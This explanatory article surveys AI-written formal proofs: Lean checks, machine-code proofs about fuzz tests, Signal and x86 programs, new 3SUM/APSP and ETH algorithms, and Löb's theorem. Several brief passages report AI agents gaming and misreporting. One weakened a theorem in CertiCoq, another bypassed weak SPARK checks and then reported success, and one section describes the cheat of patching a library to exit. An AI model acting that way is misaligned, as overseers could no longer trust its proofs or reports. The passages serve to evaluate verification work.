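Buzzard's post on Xena lists four questions to ask before believing that Lean has verified a theorem, particularly if an AI wrote the code. He asks whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, which axioms it uses, and whether a separate checker agrees.

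Compiling a proof can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he first put the code in a sandbox, because a Lean file can run code that deletes the user's files. His computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

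Lean can list the axioms that any theorem depends on, normally at most three standard ones. An unfinished proof shows up in the list because Lean treats the missing part as an additional axiom. The list can also change when nothing is wrong with the proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem about even numbers that used two of the standard axioms in one release of Lean and all three in the next, because Lean had begun using a different library proof to support it.

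A separate checker can catch tricks that the axiom list misses. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* describes several small files built to contain false or misleading theorems. One switched off Lean's proof check and "proved" that 2 + 2 = 5. It compiled with an empty axiom list, but two separate checks rejected it. Another "proved" the same equation by changing the meaning of the plus sign. It passed every automatic check, so only someone who read the definitions would notice the change.

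Artificial Wasteland checked the 26 Lean files behind its own web pages against all four questions. Six checkers accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled with the newest release, and eight theorems used an axiom not listed on the pages. Thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved. This was the most common fault, and a proof checker could not have found it.

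## Proofs about software in use

People often call a program "formally verified" when someone has proved a few statements about one version of it. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to drop the phrase and say which properties of which program they proved. That advice is useful for the projects below, in which AI systems proved properties of real software, including the code behind the messaging app Signal. Some proofs show only that a program never crashes, while others show that an attacker who steals a key cannot read earlier messages. Some cover source code, and others cover the machine code that a processor runs.

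### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

To fuzz a library, developers write a fuzz test, a short program that passes a block of bytes from the fuzzer to the library. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests continuously for many open-source libraries. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, the company behind lf-lean, announced proofs that 239 of these fuzz tests, for 123 libraries, never crash.

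Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the steps:

1. A compiler combines the fuzz test, the library and everything they depend on into one executable for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. It also inserts checks that make the program crash on an invalid memory access, which might otherwise corrupt data without anyone noticing.
2. A tool generates the theorem from the executable, a formal semantics of RISC-V and a model of how Linux runs a process. Nobody writes any of the theorem by hand.
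3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's proof checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the tool generates a new theorem for the patched version.

According to the theorem, the program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a memory error or a failed assertion. The theorem covers every memory layout and every response from Linux that the model allows. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could cover only a tiny fraction of them. Raising the 64 MB limit means changing a setting, then regenerating the theorems and proving them again.

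Some fuzz tests check for more than crashes. A test might compress its input, decompress the result and stop with an error if the output differs from the original input. A proof that this test never fails also shows that decompression recovers the original.

An agent could cheat at this task by patching a library to exit as soon as it starts, because it would then never crash. The agent therefore loses credit for each patch and earns some credit for proving which inputs the patch affects. The project also logs and audits every patch.

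The agents found hundreds of bugs, some unnoticed for years. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the example of a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where an agent had to patch a library, the theorem applies only to the patched version, not to the old one that some people still run.

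### Why the proofs are so long

The proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq. According to OpenNET, an executable with 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. The seL4 proof needed about 23 lines for each line of C, and a line of C usually compiles to several instructions.

Even a small parser compiles to a sizeable executable, because the compiler adds start-up code, the parts of the standard C library that the parser uses, and the memory checks. Proofs about machine code also need details that a C programmer takes for granted. In C, one can state that a buffer holds n bytes. At the level of instructions, one has to state which register holds the buffer's address and that nothing else the program stores will overwrite the buffer, then prove that both remain true after each instruction that might change them. Every loop still needs an invariant,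 but it describes registers and memory addresses instead of named variables.

In exchange, there is no need to trust the compiler that built the program, because a proof about the executable covers whatever the compiler produced, including its mistakes. The original seL4 proof assumed the compiler was correct.

Lim and colleagues list what still has to be right: the fuzz test, the theorem, the models of RISC-V and Linux, Rocq's proof checker, and the machine it runs on. Keles welcomes the move to machine code but considers the remaining trusted base huge. He thinks a bug report is easier to trust than a claim of correctness, since anyone can run the reported input and watch the program fail. One mistake in the model of Linux can make a claim about all inputs wrong.

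In one case, Anthropic also had Claude prove that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows RFC 1950, the document that defines the format. This is a much stronger result than proving that the code doesn't crash, since a program can avoid crashing and still return the wrong data.

### Uses that a fuzz test never tries

A fuzz test usually makes the same few calls to a library every time, and Lim and colleagues argue that a proof about the test is therefore not a proof about the library. They illustrate this with a small invented library that reads data in pieces. Its central function works roughly like this:

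```
read(h, buffer, len):
    if h.pos ≥ h.size: return 0
    if len > h.size: len = h.size
    copy len bytes of the data, starting at h.pos
    h.pos = h.pos + len
```

Here h.size is the length of the data and h.pos is how far the program has read. The third line is wrong because it should limit len to the bytes that remain, h.size − h.pos. The fuzz test opens the data, reads once and closes it. On that first read h.pos is 0, so the line's limit is correct. The test doesn't crash on any input, and an agent could prove that it never does.

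But suppose a program has 64 bytes of data and reads it 40 bytes at a time. The second read starts at position 40. The library allows it, because 40 is less than 64, and copies up to position 80, 16 bytes past the end.

Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs were public and found that the fuzz tests called, on average, 22.1% of the functions that a library offers to other programs. The figure was 58% for zlib, 6.5% for the JSON library cJSON and 0.7% for Varnish, a web cache.

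This measure is crude. It may understate how much the proofs cover, because a single call to a parser can run a large part of a library's code. It may also overstate coverage, because a test may call every function but only in one order.

Lim and colleagues propose replacing the fuzz test with a more general program, which they call a verification harness. The harness treats its input as a list of commands. In the example, each pair of bytes selects "open", "read" or "close" and supplies a number, such as how many bytes to read. The harness skips any call that the library's rules forbid, such as reading after closing. A proof that the harness never crashes would cover every program that follows the rules, and an attempt to prove this for the faulty library would fail at the second read.

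AI agents wrote such programs for the 29 libraries from the code and documentation, and the researchers checked them by hand. On average, the programs called 89.3% of each library's functions. When Lim and colleagues used the programs for ordinary testing, they found new bugs, though they don't say how many or how serious. These bugs are better evidence for their objection than the invented example, since the libraries already had proofs.

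They have not proved the new theorems but have released them as challenges for others. The proofs should be harder, because the library's memory now carries over from one call to the next. In the example, the proof must show that every function preserves the invariant that h.pos never exceeds h.size. After the two reads above, h.pos is 80 and h.size is 64, so the faulty library breaks the invariant.

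The rules about legal use also become part of the trusted base, and a rule that is too strict hides bugs. The example's harness allows only one data source to be open at a time, although Lim and colleagues list having several open at once among the uses that the fuzz test misses. They left out the cryptographic libraries OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which have over 2,000 functions each, because a harness for either would be too long for people to review properly.

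### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, announced in November 2026, proved properties much closer to what users care about. The proofs were about libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in Signal. Most earlier work on protocols like Signal's covered only the design, but a secure design doesn't protect users if the code omits a signature check. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe these as the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

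The system has an agent that writes specifications in Lean with human guidance, a formal semantics of 64-bit ARM machine code, and a team of agents that write proofs without supervision. Lean's checker compares each proof with the approved specification. This prevents an agent from quietly weakening a theorem, as Claude did in the CertiCoq project.

According to VPNLab.io (2026), in *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the agents proved ten theorems about version 0.105.4 of libsignal. They include:

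- *Forward secrecy.* Someone who steals a key today cannot use it to read earlier messages.
- *Post-compromise security.* If an attacker breaks into a device for a while and then loses access, later messages become private again.
- *Authentication.* A message that appears to come from a contact does come from that contact.
- *Handshake secrecy.* The key that two people agree on at the start of a conversation stays secret.

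The theorems are about a small command-line program that uses libsignal to start a conversation between two people and exchange messages. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) stresses that this is less than the whole library. Like the fuzz tests, the proof does not cover functions that the program never calls.

The proofs use two models of an attacker. A symbolic proof assumes that the attacker can intercept, change and resend messages but cannot decrypt them without the right key. A computational proof treats messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any program with a limited running time, and shows that the attacker's chance of success is tiny if the underlying ciphers are secure. The computational proofs here cover attackers with ordinary computers. Only a symbolic proof of handshake secrecy covers an attacker with a future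 quantum computer, so that guarantee depends on the more idealised model.

The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, though *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives a lower figure of over three million. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine semantics that people have to trust. That is a small fraction of the total, but more than four times the 5,600 lines of definitions that Buzzard doubted anyone had checked in full. VPNLab.io reports that people reviewed every specification. The agents also flagged roughly 1% of the code base for closer human review.

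AlphaProof Code found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal it examined. That could mean that the code is good or that the specifications are too weak to rule out bugs. The team therefore put two long-fixed bugs back into test copies of the program. In both cases, the system proved that the faulty version violated one of the symbolic theorems. This is stronger evidence than a failure to prove the faulty version secure, which might only have meant that the agents weren't good enough to find a proof. Still, the team already knew about both bugs, and two examples cannot show how many others the specifications would miss.

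The proofs leave out group chats, use across several devices, the Android and iOS apps, key generation, and leaks through timing or power use. They also assume that the cryptographic building blocks are sound. An attacker who could predict the keys a phone generates could read its messages even if every theorem were true. WhatsApp also uses the Signal protocol, but the proofs do not cover WhatsApp's own software.

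### An x86 program from start to finish

The proofs about fuzz tests used RISC-V executables and musl, a compact version of the standard C library. Most people run the same libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, a larger and more heavily optimised version. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a first step towards proofs about this more common setup. In mid-September 2026, the security companies Zellic and V12 used frontier AI models and human experts to start building a Lean model of 64-bit x86 programs under Linux. On 30 October they published a proof about a complete program that uses glibc.

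The function strcmp, which compares two pieces of text, shows how much harder x86 can be. In musl, compiled for RISC-V, it has 14 instructions, including 4 jumps and 1 return. Glibc contains several versions and picks one to suit the processor. The one it picked here has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps and 12 returns. The team could not avoid it, because glibc calls strcmp while starting up, before the program's own code runs. In general, glibc on x86 runs about ten times as many distinct instructions during start-up as musl does on RISC-V.

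The theorem follows the process from the moment Linux loads it until it exits, including its use of memory, input and output. It says that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way. A run may also crash or get stuck during start-up, though the theorem limits what it may do before then, such as what it may print. The proof also assumes that:

- the processor matches the one in the team's development machine
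- Linux never refuses a request for memory
- nothing outside the process interferes with it.

A user with a different processor might get a different version of strcmp, which the proof does not cover. The project is at an earlier stage than the one on fuzz tests, and its main result so far is that such proofs are possible on x86.

### Proofs about source code

Proofs about source code are shorter, but they assume that the compiler is correct. In a project from July 2026, AI agents wrote new security software in SPARK, together with annotations for SPARK's automatic verifier, GNATprove. The software runs without an operating system and includes classical and post-quantum cryptography, the TLS 1.3 protocol that protects web traffic, and a client for the chat network Matrix. GNATprove proved 49,280 proof obligations, which are statements it derives from the software and its annotations.

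These proofs show that selected cryptographic functions return correct results, but for the rest of the code they show only that it has no run-time errors, such as an overflow or an access outside an array. A cipher with one wrong constant could be proved free of run-time errors and still encrypt everything incorrectly. GNATprove missed some defects, which the project resolved by testing published inputs whose correct outputs are known, connecting the software to other implementations, and having people review the specifications. Where the checks were weak, the agent tried to bypass them and then reported success.

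*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that AI agents proved roughly 5,100 theorems about cryptographic code in Rust. The proofs take up 125,000 lines of Lean, not counting the theorem statements and supporting definitions. Only 14 proofs have more than 500 lines, and theorems with proofs of under 100 lines account for over half the total. The agents' proofs are wordier than human ones, even though the agents were prompted to keep them short and Lean automated some of the steps.

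Agents can also choose what to prove. In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), an automated workflow on GitHub studies a code base, writes specifications for it and proves theorems in Lean, with almost no human work. It produced over 1,200 theorems about three code bases and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs are easier to judge than the theorems, because a developer can reproduce a bug, while the theorems rely on specifications the agents wrote and presumably on their own Lean translations of the code.

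### What the proofs cost

The projects measured their proofs and human work in different ways, and nobody has published a like-for-like comparison.

| Project | What the proofs are about | Size | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | RISC-V machine code: fuzz tests never crash | About 180 million lines | No handwritten theorems; audit of patches |
| AlphaProof Code | ARM machine code: security of one-to-one messages | About 6.5 million lines | Four-week project; review of every specification |
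| Zellic and V12 | x86 machine code: one program ends as specified | Not reported | About six weeks to first release, with expert guidance |
| SPARK software | Source code: no run-time errors, some correct results | 49,280 proof obligations | Supervision cost 20 to 40 times lower than by hand |
| Cryptography in Rust | Source code: properties of cryptographic functions | 125,000 lines | Not reported |
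| Lean Squad | Theorems about three code bases | Over 1,200 theorems | Almost none |

The Rust project estimates that a proof from scratch costs a few dollars per line of code, though this varies a lot with the algorithm and the model. Verifying seL4 took half a person-day of specialist work per line. The gap is very large, even if the comparison is unfair. A C kernel such as seL4 is harder to verify than cryptographic functions in Rust, which prevents many memory errors by design. The Rust estimate also seems to cover payments for the models but not the time of the people who directed them.

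Proofs about machine code probably cost much more per line of source because they are much longer. Lim and colleagues list the agents' token use among the things that must fall before proofs become as routine as fuzzing. A token is a short piece of text, and AI companies charge by the token. Reusing proofs would also help, since many programs depend on the same libraries. Google told Wired that AlphaProof Code needs a lot of computation. VPNLab.io reports that Chaudhuri thinks the method is still far from being able to cover all software.

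The need for human attention is harder to reduce. Somebody has to read the theorems and the models of the machine, even if nobody needs to read 180 million lines of Rocq. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by about a thousand. For older projects such as CompCert and seL4, experts reviewed the claims at length and other researchers built on the results, which exposed bugs. Too few experts exist to do the same for a thousand times as many projects.

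### Timing, other processors and physical faults

A formal semantics usually leaves out how long each instruction takes, but those times can reveal secrets. Suppose a program checks a password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. It takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first four letters are correct than a guess whose first letter is wrong, so an attacker who measures the delay can find the password letter by letter. A slower version that always checks every letter gives the same answers, so both versions satisfy a specification that covers only the answers.

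One can prove something about timing by having the model also record, for example, which way each branch goes and which memory addresses the program uses, and then proving that this record is the same whatever the secret is. This record is only a substitute for measuring time, because on some processors a single instruction, such as division, takes longer for some numbers than for others.

A theorem about one executable does not automatically apply to another compiled from the same source code. The compiler produces different instructions for each processor and may introduce different bugs, and some libraries contain separate code for each type of machine. Although the proof is not a guarantee for the second executable, it is still useful evidence, since a buffer overflow in shared C code would normally appear on every processor.

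Processors also do things that a simple model leaves out. To save time, most modern ones start on instructions before it is clear whether the program will need them, and discard the results if it doesn't. The discarded work can leave traces in the processor's cache, which attackers have used to read secrets from programs with no ordinary bugs. On some chips, repeatedly reading the same rows of memory can also flip bits in neighbouring rows, which breaks the x86 proof's assumption that nothing outside interferes with the process.

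Neither the RISC-V model nor the x86 model covers programs that run several threads at once. Such a program can work a million times and then fail because two threads reached the same data in an unusual order. Many servers and most web browsers run several threads, so proofs about them will need a larger model, with more for people to check.

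## Proofs about algorithms

A theorem about an algorithm, unlike a proof about an executable, leaves out compilers, overflow and limited memory. Researchers ask whether an algorithm is correct, how many steps it takes, and whether any other algorithm could take fewer. The last two questions require a cost model, which defines which steps to count and how much weight to give each one.

### Binary search

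Binary search looks for x in a sorted list by comparing it with the middle item, then discarding the half that cannot contain it:

```
search(x, list):
    if list is empty: return "absent"
    m = the middle item (the left one of two if the length is even)
    if x = m: return "present"
    if x < m: return search(x, the items before m)
    else:     return search(x, the items after m)
```

This analysis counts only probes, where a probe is a comparison of x with one item. The claim is that searching n items takes at most ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 probes, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For a million items, that is at most 20 probes.

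The proof is by induction on n. A list of one item takes one probe, and log₂ 1 = 0, so the bound holds. For a longer list, the first probe leaves at most n/2 items. If any remain, the bound for shorter lists gives at most ⌊log₂(n/2)⌋ + 1 further probes, which equals ⌊log₂ n⌋ because log₂(n/2) = log₂ n − 1. With the first probe, the total is at most ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1.

The bound does not cover the time spent reaching each item. In a linked list, where each item records only the location of the next, reaching the middle takes n/2 steps, so the whole search takes about n steps with the same number of probes. A program can also implement the method incorrectly. Many programs find the middle position by adding the first and last positions and halving the sum, but the sum can overflow. Java's standard library contained this bug for about nine years.

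No algorithm that reads the list only through probes can beat this bound. Suppose an algorithm makes at most k probes. Its first probe is always at the same position, its second is at one of two positions (depending on whether x was smaller or larger), its third is at one of four, and so on. Over all possible runs, it can therefore probe at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1 different positions. If it never probed some position, it could not distinguish a list with x there from a list with a slightly different value there. So 2^k − 1 must be at least n, and the smallest such k is ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1.

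This lower bound covers infinitely many algorithms, including ones nobody has thought of, but it holds only within its cost model. A hash table falls outside that model because it computes where to look from x itself, and it usually needs only a few steps however long the list is.

### Stating a running time in Lean

Lean's mathematical library defines sorted lists and rounded logarithms, but the number of probes is harder to define. In Lean, two functions are equal if they return the same result for every input. Merge sort and insertion sort both return a list of numbers in increasing order, so they are provably the same function in Lean. Merge sort is much faster on long lists, so running time cannot be a property of the function.

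One remedy is to have the function return a count along with its answer. Each call to "search" would add 1 for its own probe to the count returned by the recursive call. This is simple, but the reader has to trust whoever placed the counter. If the author forgot to count a slow step, such as copying half the list, the theorem could still be proved, but it would not account for that work.

A safer approach is to define a whole machine in Lean, including how many steps each instruction takes, and to write the algorithm as a program for that machine. This ensures that no step is left out, but it makes the proofs longer. Theorists usually choose the word RAM, a model in which memory consists of numbered cells, each holding a number of limited size, and each basic operation on a cell takes one step. A Turing machine has to move along its tape to reach distant data, so it may need roughly the square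 of the number of steps a word RAM needs. A proof that an algorithm takes n^1.9992 steps instead of n² therefore has to specify the machine.

### Faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to 0. The textbook method sorts the numbers and then, for each number a, looks for two others that add up to −a, starting with the smallest and largest and moving inwards. This takes n passes of up to n steps each, or about n² steps in total.

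The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. One textbook method takes each point k in turn and checks, for every pair of points, whether going through k is shorter than the shortest route found so far. This takes about n³ steps.

For decades, nobody could find an algorithm that solves 3SUM with a running-time exponent below 2 or APSP with one below 3. Researchers hypothesized that no such algorithm exists for either problem on a word RAM. They used reductions to show that many other problems are at least as hard, meaning that a faster algorithm for any of them would also give a faster one for 3SUM or APSP.

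Both hypotheses are false. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, gave the first algorithms with lower exponents, based on one that an internal Anthropic model had discovered:

| | 3SUM | APSP |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook exponent | 2 | 3 |
| New exponent | 1.9992 | 2.9995 |
| Exponent proved in Lean | 1.9992 | 2.99942 |
| Input size at which the saving reaches a factor of two, ignoring constants | 2^1250 | 2^2000 |

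Known reductions turn both problems into one about sets. The input is two collections of N sets each, all drawn from the same D elements, where D is much smaller than N, and a list of N²/√D pairs, with one set from each collection. The task is to count the elements that the two sets in each listed pair share. Checking the pairs one at a time takes about N²√D steps. Fast matrix multiplication computes the counts for all N² possible pairs in slightly more than N² steps. The new algorithm computes them only for the listed pairs, in about N²/D^0.063 steps.

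Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, explain the saving with an identity:

```
  (x₁ + p₁)(y₁ + q₁) + (x₂ − p₁)y₁
+ (x₁ + p₂)(y₂ + q₂) + (x₂ − p₂)y₂
+ x₁(y₃ − q₁ − q₂)   + x₂y₃
− (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)   =   p₁q₁ + p₂q₂
```

The right-hand side is the kind of sum used in matrix multiplication. It takes two multiplications, while the left-hand side takes seven. But the identity holds for any x and y, and Karingula and Lovett choose them so that each of the first six products also helps to compute other entries of the matrix. Each entry still requires one product of its own, so if each shared product is used for k entries, the average is 1 + 6/k multiplications per entry. With k = 81, that is about 1.07 instead of 2. The algorithm applies the rule repeatedly, halving the length of the sums each time. The figure of 1.07 assumes that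 all entries are needed. When fewer are needed, each product is shared among fewer entries, and much of the proof is devoted to showing that the algorithm still saves enough multiplications.

Earlier lower bounds for restricted kinds of algorithm still hold. For example, an algorithm for 3SUM needs about n² tests if it can get information about its input only by testing the sign of weighted sums of three numbers. If the sums can include six numbers, about n(log n)² tests are enough. The new algorithms avoid these restrictions by reducing the problems to counting triangles in a network, then counting the triangles by multiplying matrices of whole numbers.

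### Who did what, and what Lean checked

An Anthropic employee had asked the model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a fast algorithm for that problem, in a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. In September 2026, Anthropic gave the result to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed.

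They simplified and strengthened the algorithm. They replaced the model's reduction with ones already in the literature, removed the need for random choices when the inputs are whole numbers, and turned the method into a data structure that can answer queries not known in advance. The data structure also refuted parts of three further conjectures.

After the paper was complete, Anthropic used an internal model to write machine-checked proofs in Lean of the paper's main results and every earlier result they depend on. The formalised theorems listed in the paper cover 3SUM and APSP for whole numbers of limited size, but not the data structure or the versions for real numbers.

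Later in October, AI models refuted a more famous hypothesis. The 3-SAT problem is to determine whether n on-off switches can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was that, for some fixed c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that takes 2^o(n) steps, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. A model at OpenAI also found such an algorithm. Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

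The Lean versions of these two results show why the exact statement matters. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's paper gives a bound of 2^O(n log log n/√log n), but its Lean proof establishes a slightly larger one, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. Both bounds refute the hypothesis.

Both companies' Lean proofs also counted steps on a different theoretical machine from the one in their papers. Carlos Toledo, an independent researcher, pointed out that the argument connecting the two machines was informal. On 6 November he reported Lean checks, written by Claude agents, that closed the gap, though parts of the connecting argument are still in prose. The choice of machine matters little for ETH, because even squaring the running time only doubles the exponent, which still grows more slowly than any fixed multiple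 of n. But for 3SUM, the slowdown from squaring the running time would far outweigh the improvement.

### From theorem to usable code

The new 3SUM algorithm saves a factor of n^0.0008. For a billion numbers, this factor is about 1.017, which means about 1.7% fewer steps. A method that saved only a factor of log₂ n, which the old hypothesis allowed, would reduce the number of steps by a factor of about 30.

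These figures ignore constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. Karingula and Lovett's theorem applies only to matrices with at least D^486 rows and columns, so even when D = 2, the matrices must have at least 2^486 of each, far more than any computer could store.

The refutation of ETH is even further from practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the refutation's own settings that the algorithm does nothing cleverer than try every combination of variables (switches) on inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (conditions).

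The theorems in their present form are unlikely to make route planning faster, but they remain important to theorists, who had used the hypotheses as evidence that many other problems were hard and must now look for other evidence. Better exponents may follow, because the reductions behind the 3SUM result lose part of the speedup. Their designers only wanted to prove hardness, so they did not try to limit that loss.

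### Searching for algorithms and testing them

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, looks for algorithms that work well in practice. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it. Language models propose changes, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes.

A high score means different things for different tasks. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's method from 1969 needs. Testing this method amounts to proving it, because anyone can expand the 48 products and check that the terms add up to the right answer for all matrices. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers about 0.7% of their computing capacity. That saving is an average over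 Google's own workloads, and nobody has proved that the rule would do well on others. But the rule was useful immediately, unlike the 3SUM algorithm.

Later work has combined search with proof. In 2025, Terence Tao and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. A second AI system proved that one of AlphaEvolve's constructions worked in general, and a third formalised the proof in Lean. Alman and Vassilevska Williams joined several of AlphaEvolve's developers on a 2026 paper about improving the exponent of matrix multiplication. They also suggest searching by computer for identities that would work better in their 3SUM algorithm.

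### Libraries and benchmarks

AI systems can prove more about algorithms if they don't have to define every data structure and cost model first. Isabelle has had a large collection of verified algorithms for years, many with proved running times. In 2021, Maximilian Haslbeck and Peter Lammich used it to verify a sorting program in LLVM, a low-level language that many compilers use. They proved that the program sorts correctly and that its running time grows no faster than n log n. The program ran about as fast as the sorting routine in a standard C++ library, so the proofs apply to code that people could use.

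Lean's counterpart is newer. *CSLib* (2026) describes a planned library of verified components that developers could assemble into larger systems, and a common language in which AI systems could specify code. Its merge sort has a proved limit on the number of comparisons, and the proof uses a counter like the one described above.

Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* is an experimental collection of research papers in mathematics and computer science that AI has translated into Lean. Lean has checked the proofs, but people still need to check that the formal statements match the papers. For a paper about running times, that includes the cost model.

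AlgoVeri, the benchmark of classical algorithms, tests correctness. Its specifications describe what each algorithm must return, so proving that a program meets its specification does not limit the program's running time. A benchmark that required such a limit would need a cost model as well as a specification for every task.

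## Self-reference and Löb's theorem

A program can contain a complete copy of its own text and compute with it. This Python program counts its own characters:

```
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nprint(len(me))'
me = s % s
print(len(me))
```

The program stores only a template of its text, s, with a gap marked %r, because a full copy would have to include a copy of the copy, and so on forever. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and turns %% into a single %. The \n stands for a line break. The result, "me", is the exact text of all three lines, and the program prints its length, 67. A program that prints its whole text instead is called a quine, and it can be written using the same kind of template.

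Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the trick works for any computation. His recursion theorem states that for any program F that takes a text and a further input x, there is a program E that gives the same result on every x as F gives on E's own text and x. In the example, F returns the length of the text. F could also be a verifier, and E would then be a program that tries to verify itself.

### Sentences about themselves

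Logic has a counterpart to the recursion theorem. If we give every formula a code number, statements about formulas become statements about numbers, which a system such as Peano arithmetic (PA) can express. The diagonal lemma states that for any property B that the system can express, there is a sentence D for which the system proves "D if and only if B is true of D's code number". Raatikainen (2015), in *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, builds D much as the program above builds its text:

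1. Let C(x) be the formula "B is true of the sentence we get by putting the number x into the formula with code x".
2. C has a code number of its own, k.
3. Let D be C(k), which means "B is true of the sentence we get by putting k into the formula with code k".
4. The formula with code k is C, and putting k into C gives D. So D is true exactly when B is true of D.

If B is the property of being unprovable in this system, then D is the sentence Kurt Gödel used in 1931. D is true exactly when the system cannot prove D.

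### Where the difficulty begins

Self-reference is not a problem by itself. Anyone can prove that the program above prints 67. An AI system can prove that its own harness never reads outside its memory, just as it could for any other program. It can also prove that its own proof checker's code follows the rules of logic, and people have verified several checkers this way.

The difficulty begins when a system tries to prove that whatever it proves is true. This claim is about the system's rules of proof, so it goes beyond showing that some code follows those rules.

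Write □P for "this system proves P". The reflection principle for P is then □P → P. What a system can prove about □ depends on three facts, called the derivability conditions. Martin Löb gave them in this form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*:

1. *If the system proves P, it also proves □P.* A proof is a finite text, and the system can reproduce the steps of checking it.
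2. *The system proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q.* Joining a proof of "if P then Q" to a proof of P gives a proof of Q.
3. *The system proves □P → □□P.* In effect, the system can carry out the argument for the first condition.

PA and ZFC meet all three. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if such a system is consistent and has axioms that a computer can recognise, it cannot prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency, so such a proof would be poor evidence of consistency anyway.

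### Löb's theorem, line by line

In 1952, the logician Leon Henkin asked about sentences that assert their own provability. Such a sentence could be true and provable, or false and unprovable, without obvious contradiction. Three years later, Löb answered that every such sentence is provable. His more general result, Löb's theorem, is that if a system proves □P → P, it also proves P.

To prove it, use the diagonal lemma to find a sentence L that is equivalent to "if this system proves L, then P". The system can then prove each of these lines:

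| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □P → P | Assumption |
| 2 | L ↔ (□L → P) | Diagonal lemma |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → P)) | Line 2, condition 1 |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → P) | Line 3, condition 2 |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □P) | Line 4, condition 2 |
| 6 | □L → □□L | Condition 3 |
| 7 | □L → □P | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □L → P | Lines 7 and 1 |
| 9 | L | Lines 8 and 2 |
| 10 | □L | Line 9, condition 1 |
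| 11 | P | Lines 8 and 10 |

Lines 2 to 7 show that if L is provable, so is P. Only line 8 uses the assumption, to get from "P is provable" to "P". Line 8 is what L states, so the system has proved L, and P follows.

Arbital's *Löb's theorem* points out that Gödel's second theorem is a special case. Let P be 0 = 1. A system that proved its own consistency would prove that □(0 = 1) is false, and therefore that □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, since an "if" statement with a false condition is true. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove 0 = 1.

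### What this means for a reasoner

A reasoner working within one such system can prove "if I prove P, then P is true" only when it can prove P. A consistent reasoner therefore cannot even prove "if I prove that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5".

This limit applies to proofs that the reasoner has not seen. For any particular text, the system can prove "if this text is a proof of P, then P". *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) credits Gödel with noticing this first. If the text is a proof of P, the system can prove P, and the "if" statement follows. If it isn't, a finite check shows that it isn't, and the "if" statement is true because its condition is false. A reasoner can therefore use any proof it has seen.

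Weaver's *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013) describes a machine that may take some action only after proving a statement A. Suppose it finds a short proof that A is provable (□A), but the proof of A itself is astronomically long. The machine cannot act, because it cannot infer A from □A.

Weaver shows that it is not enough to change the machine's rules so that a proof of □A also permits the action. For example, the machine might prove "A or □A" without being able to tell which is true. Or the rules might require a proof that A(n) is true for every number n, and the machine might prove only that, for every n, it can prove A(n).

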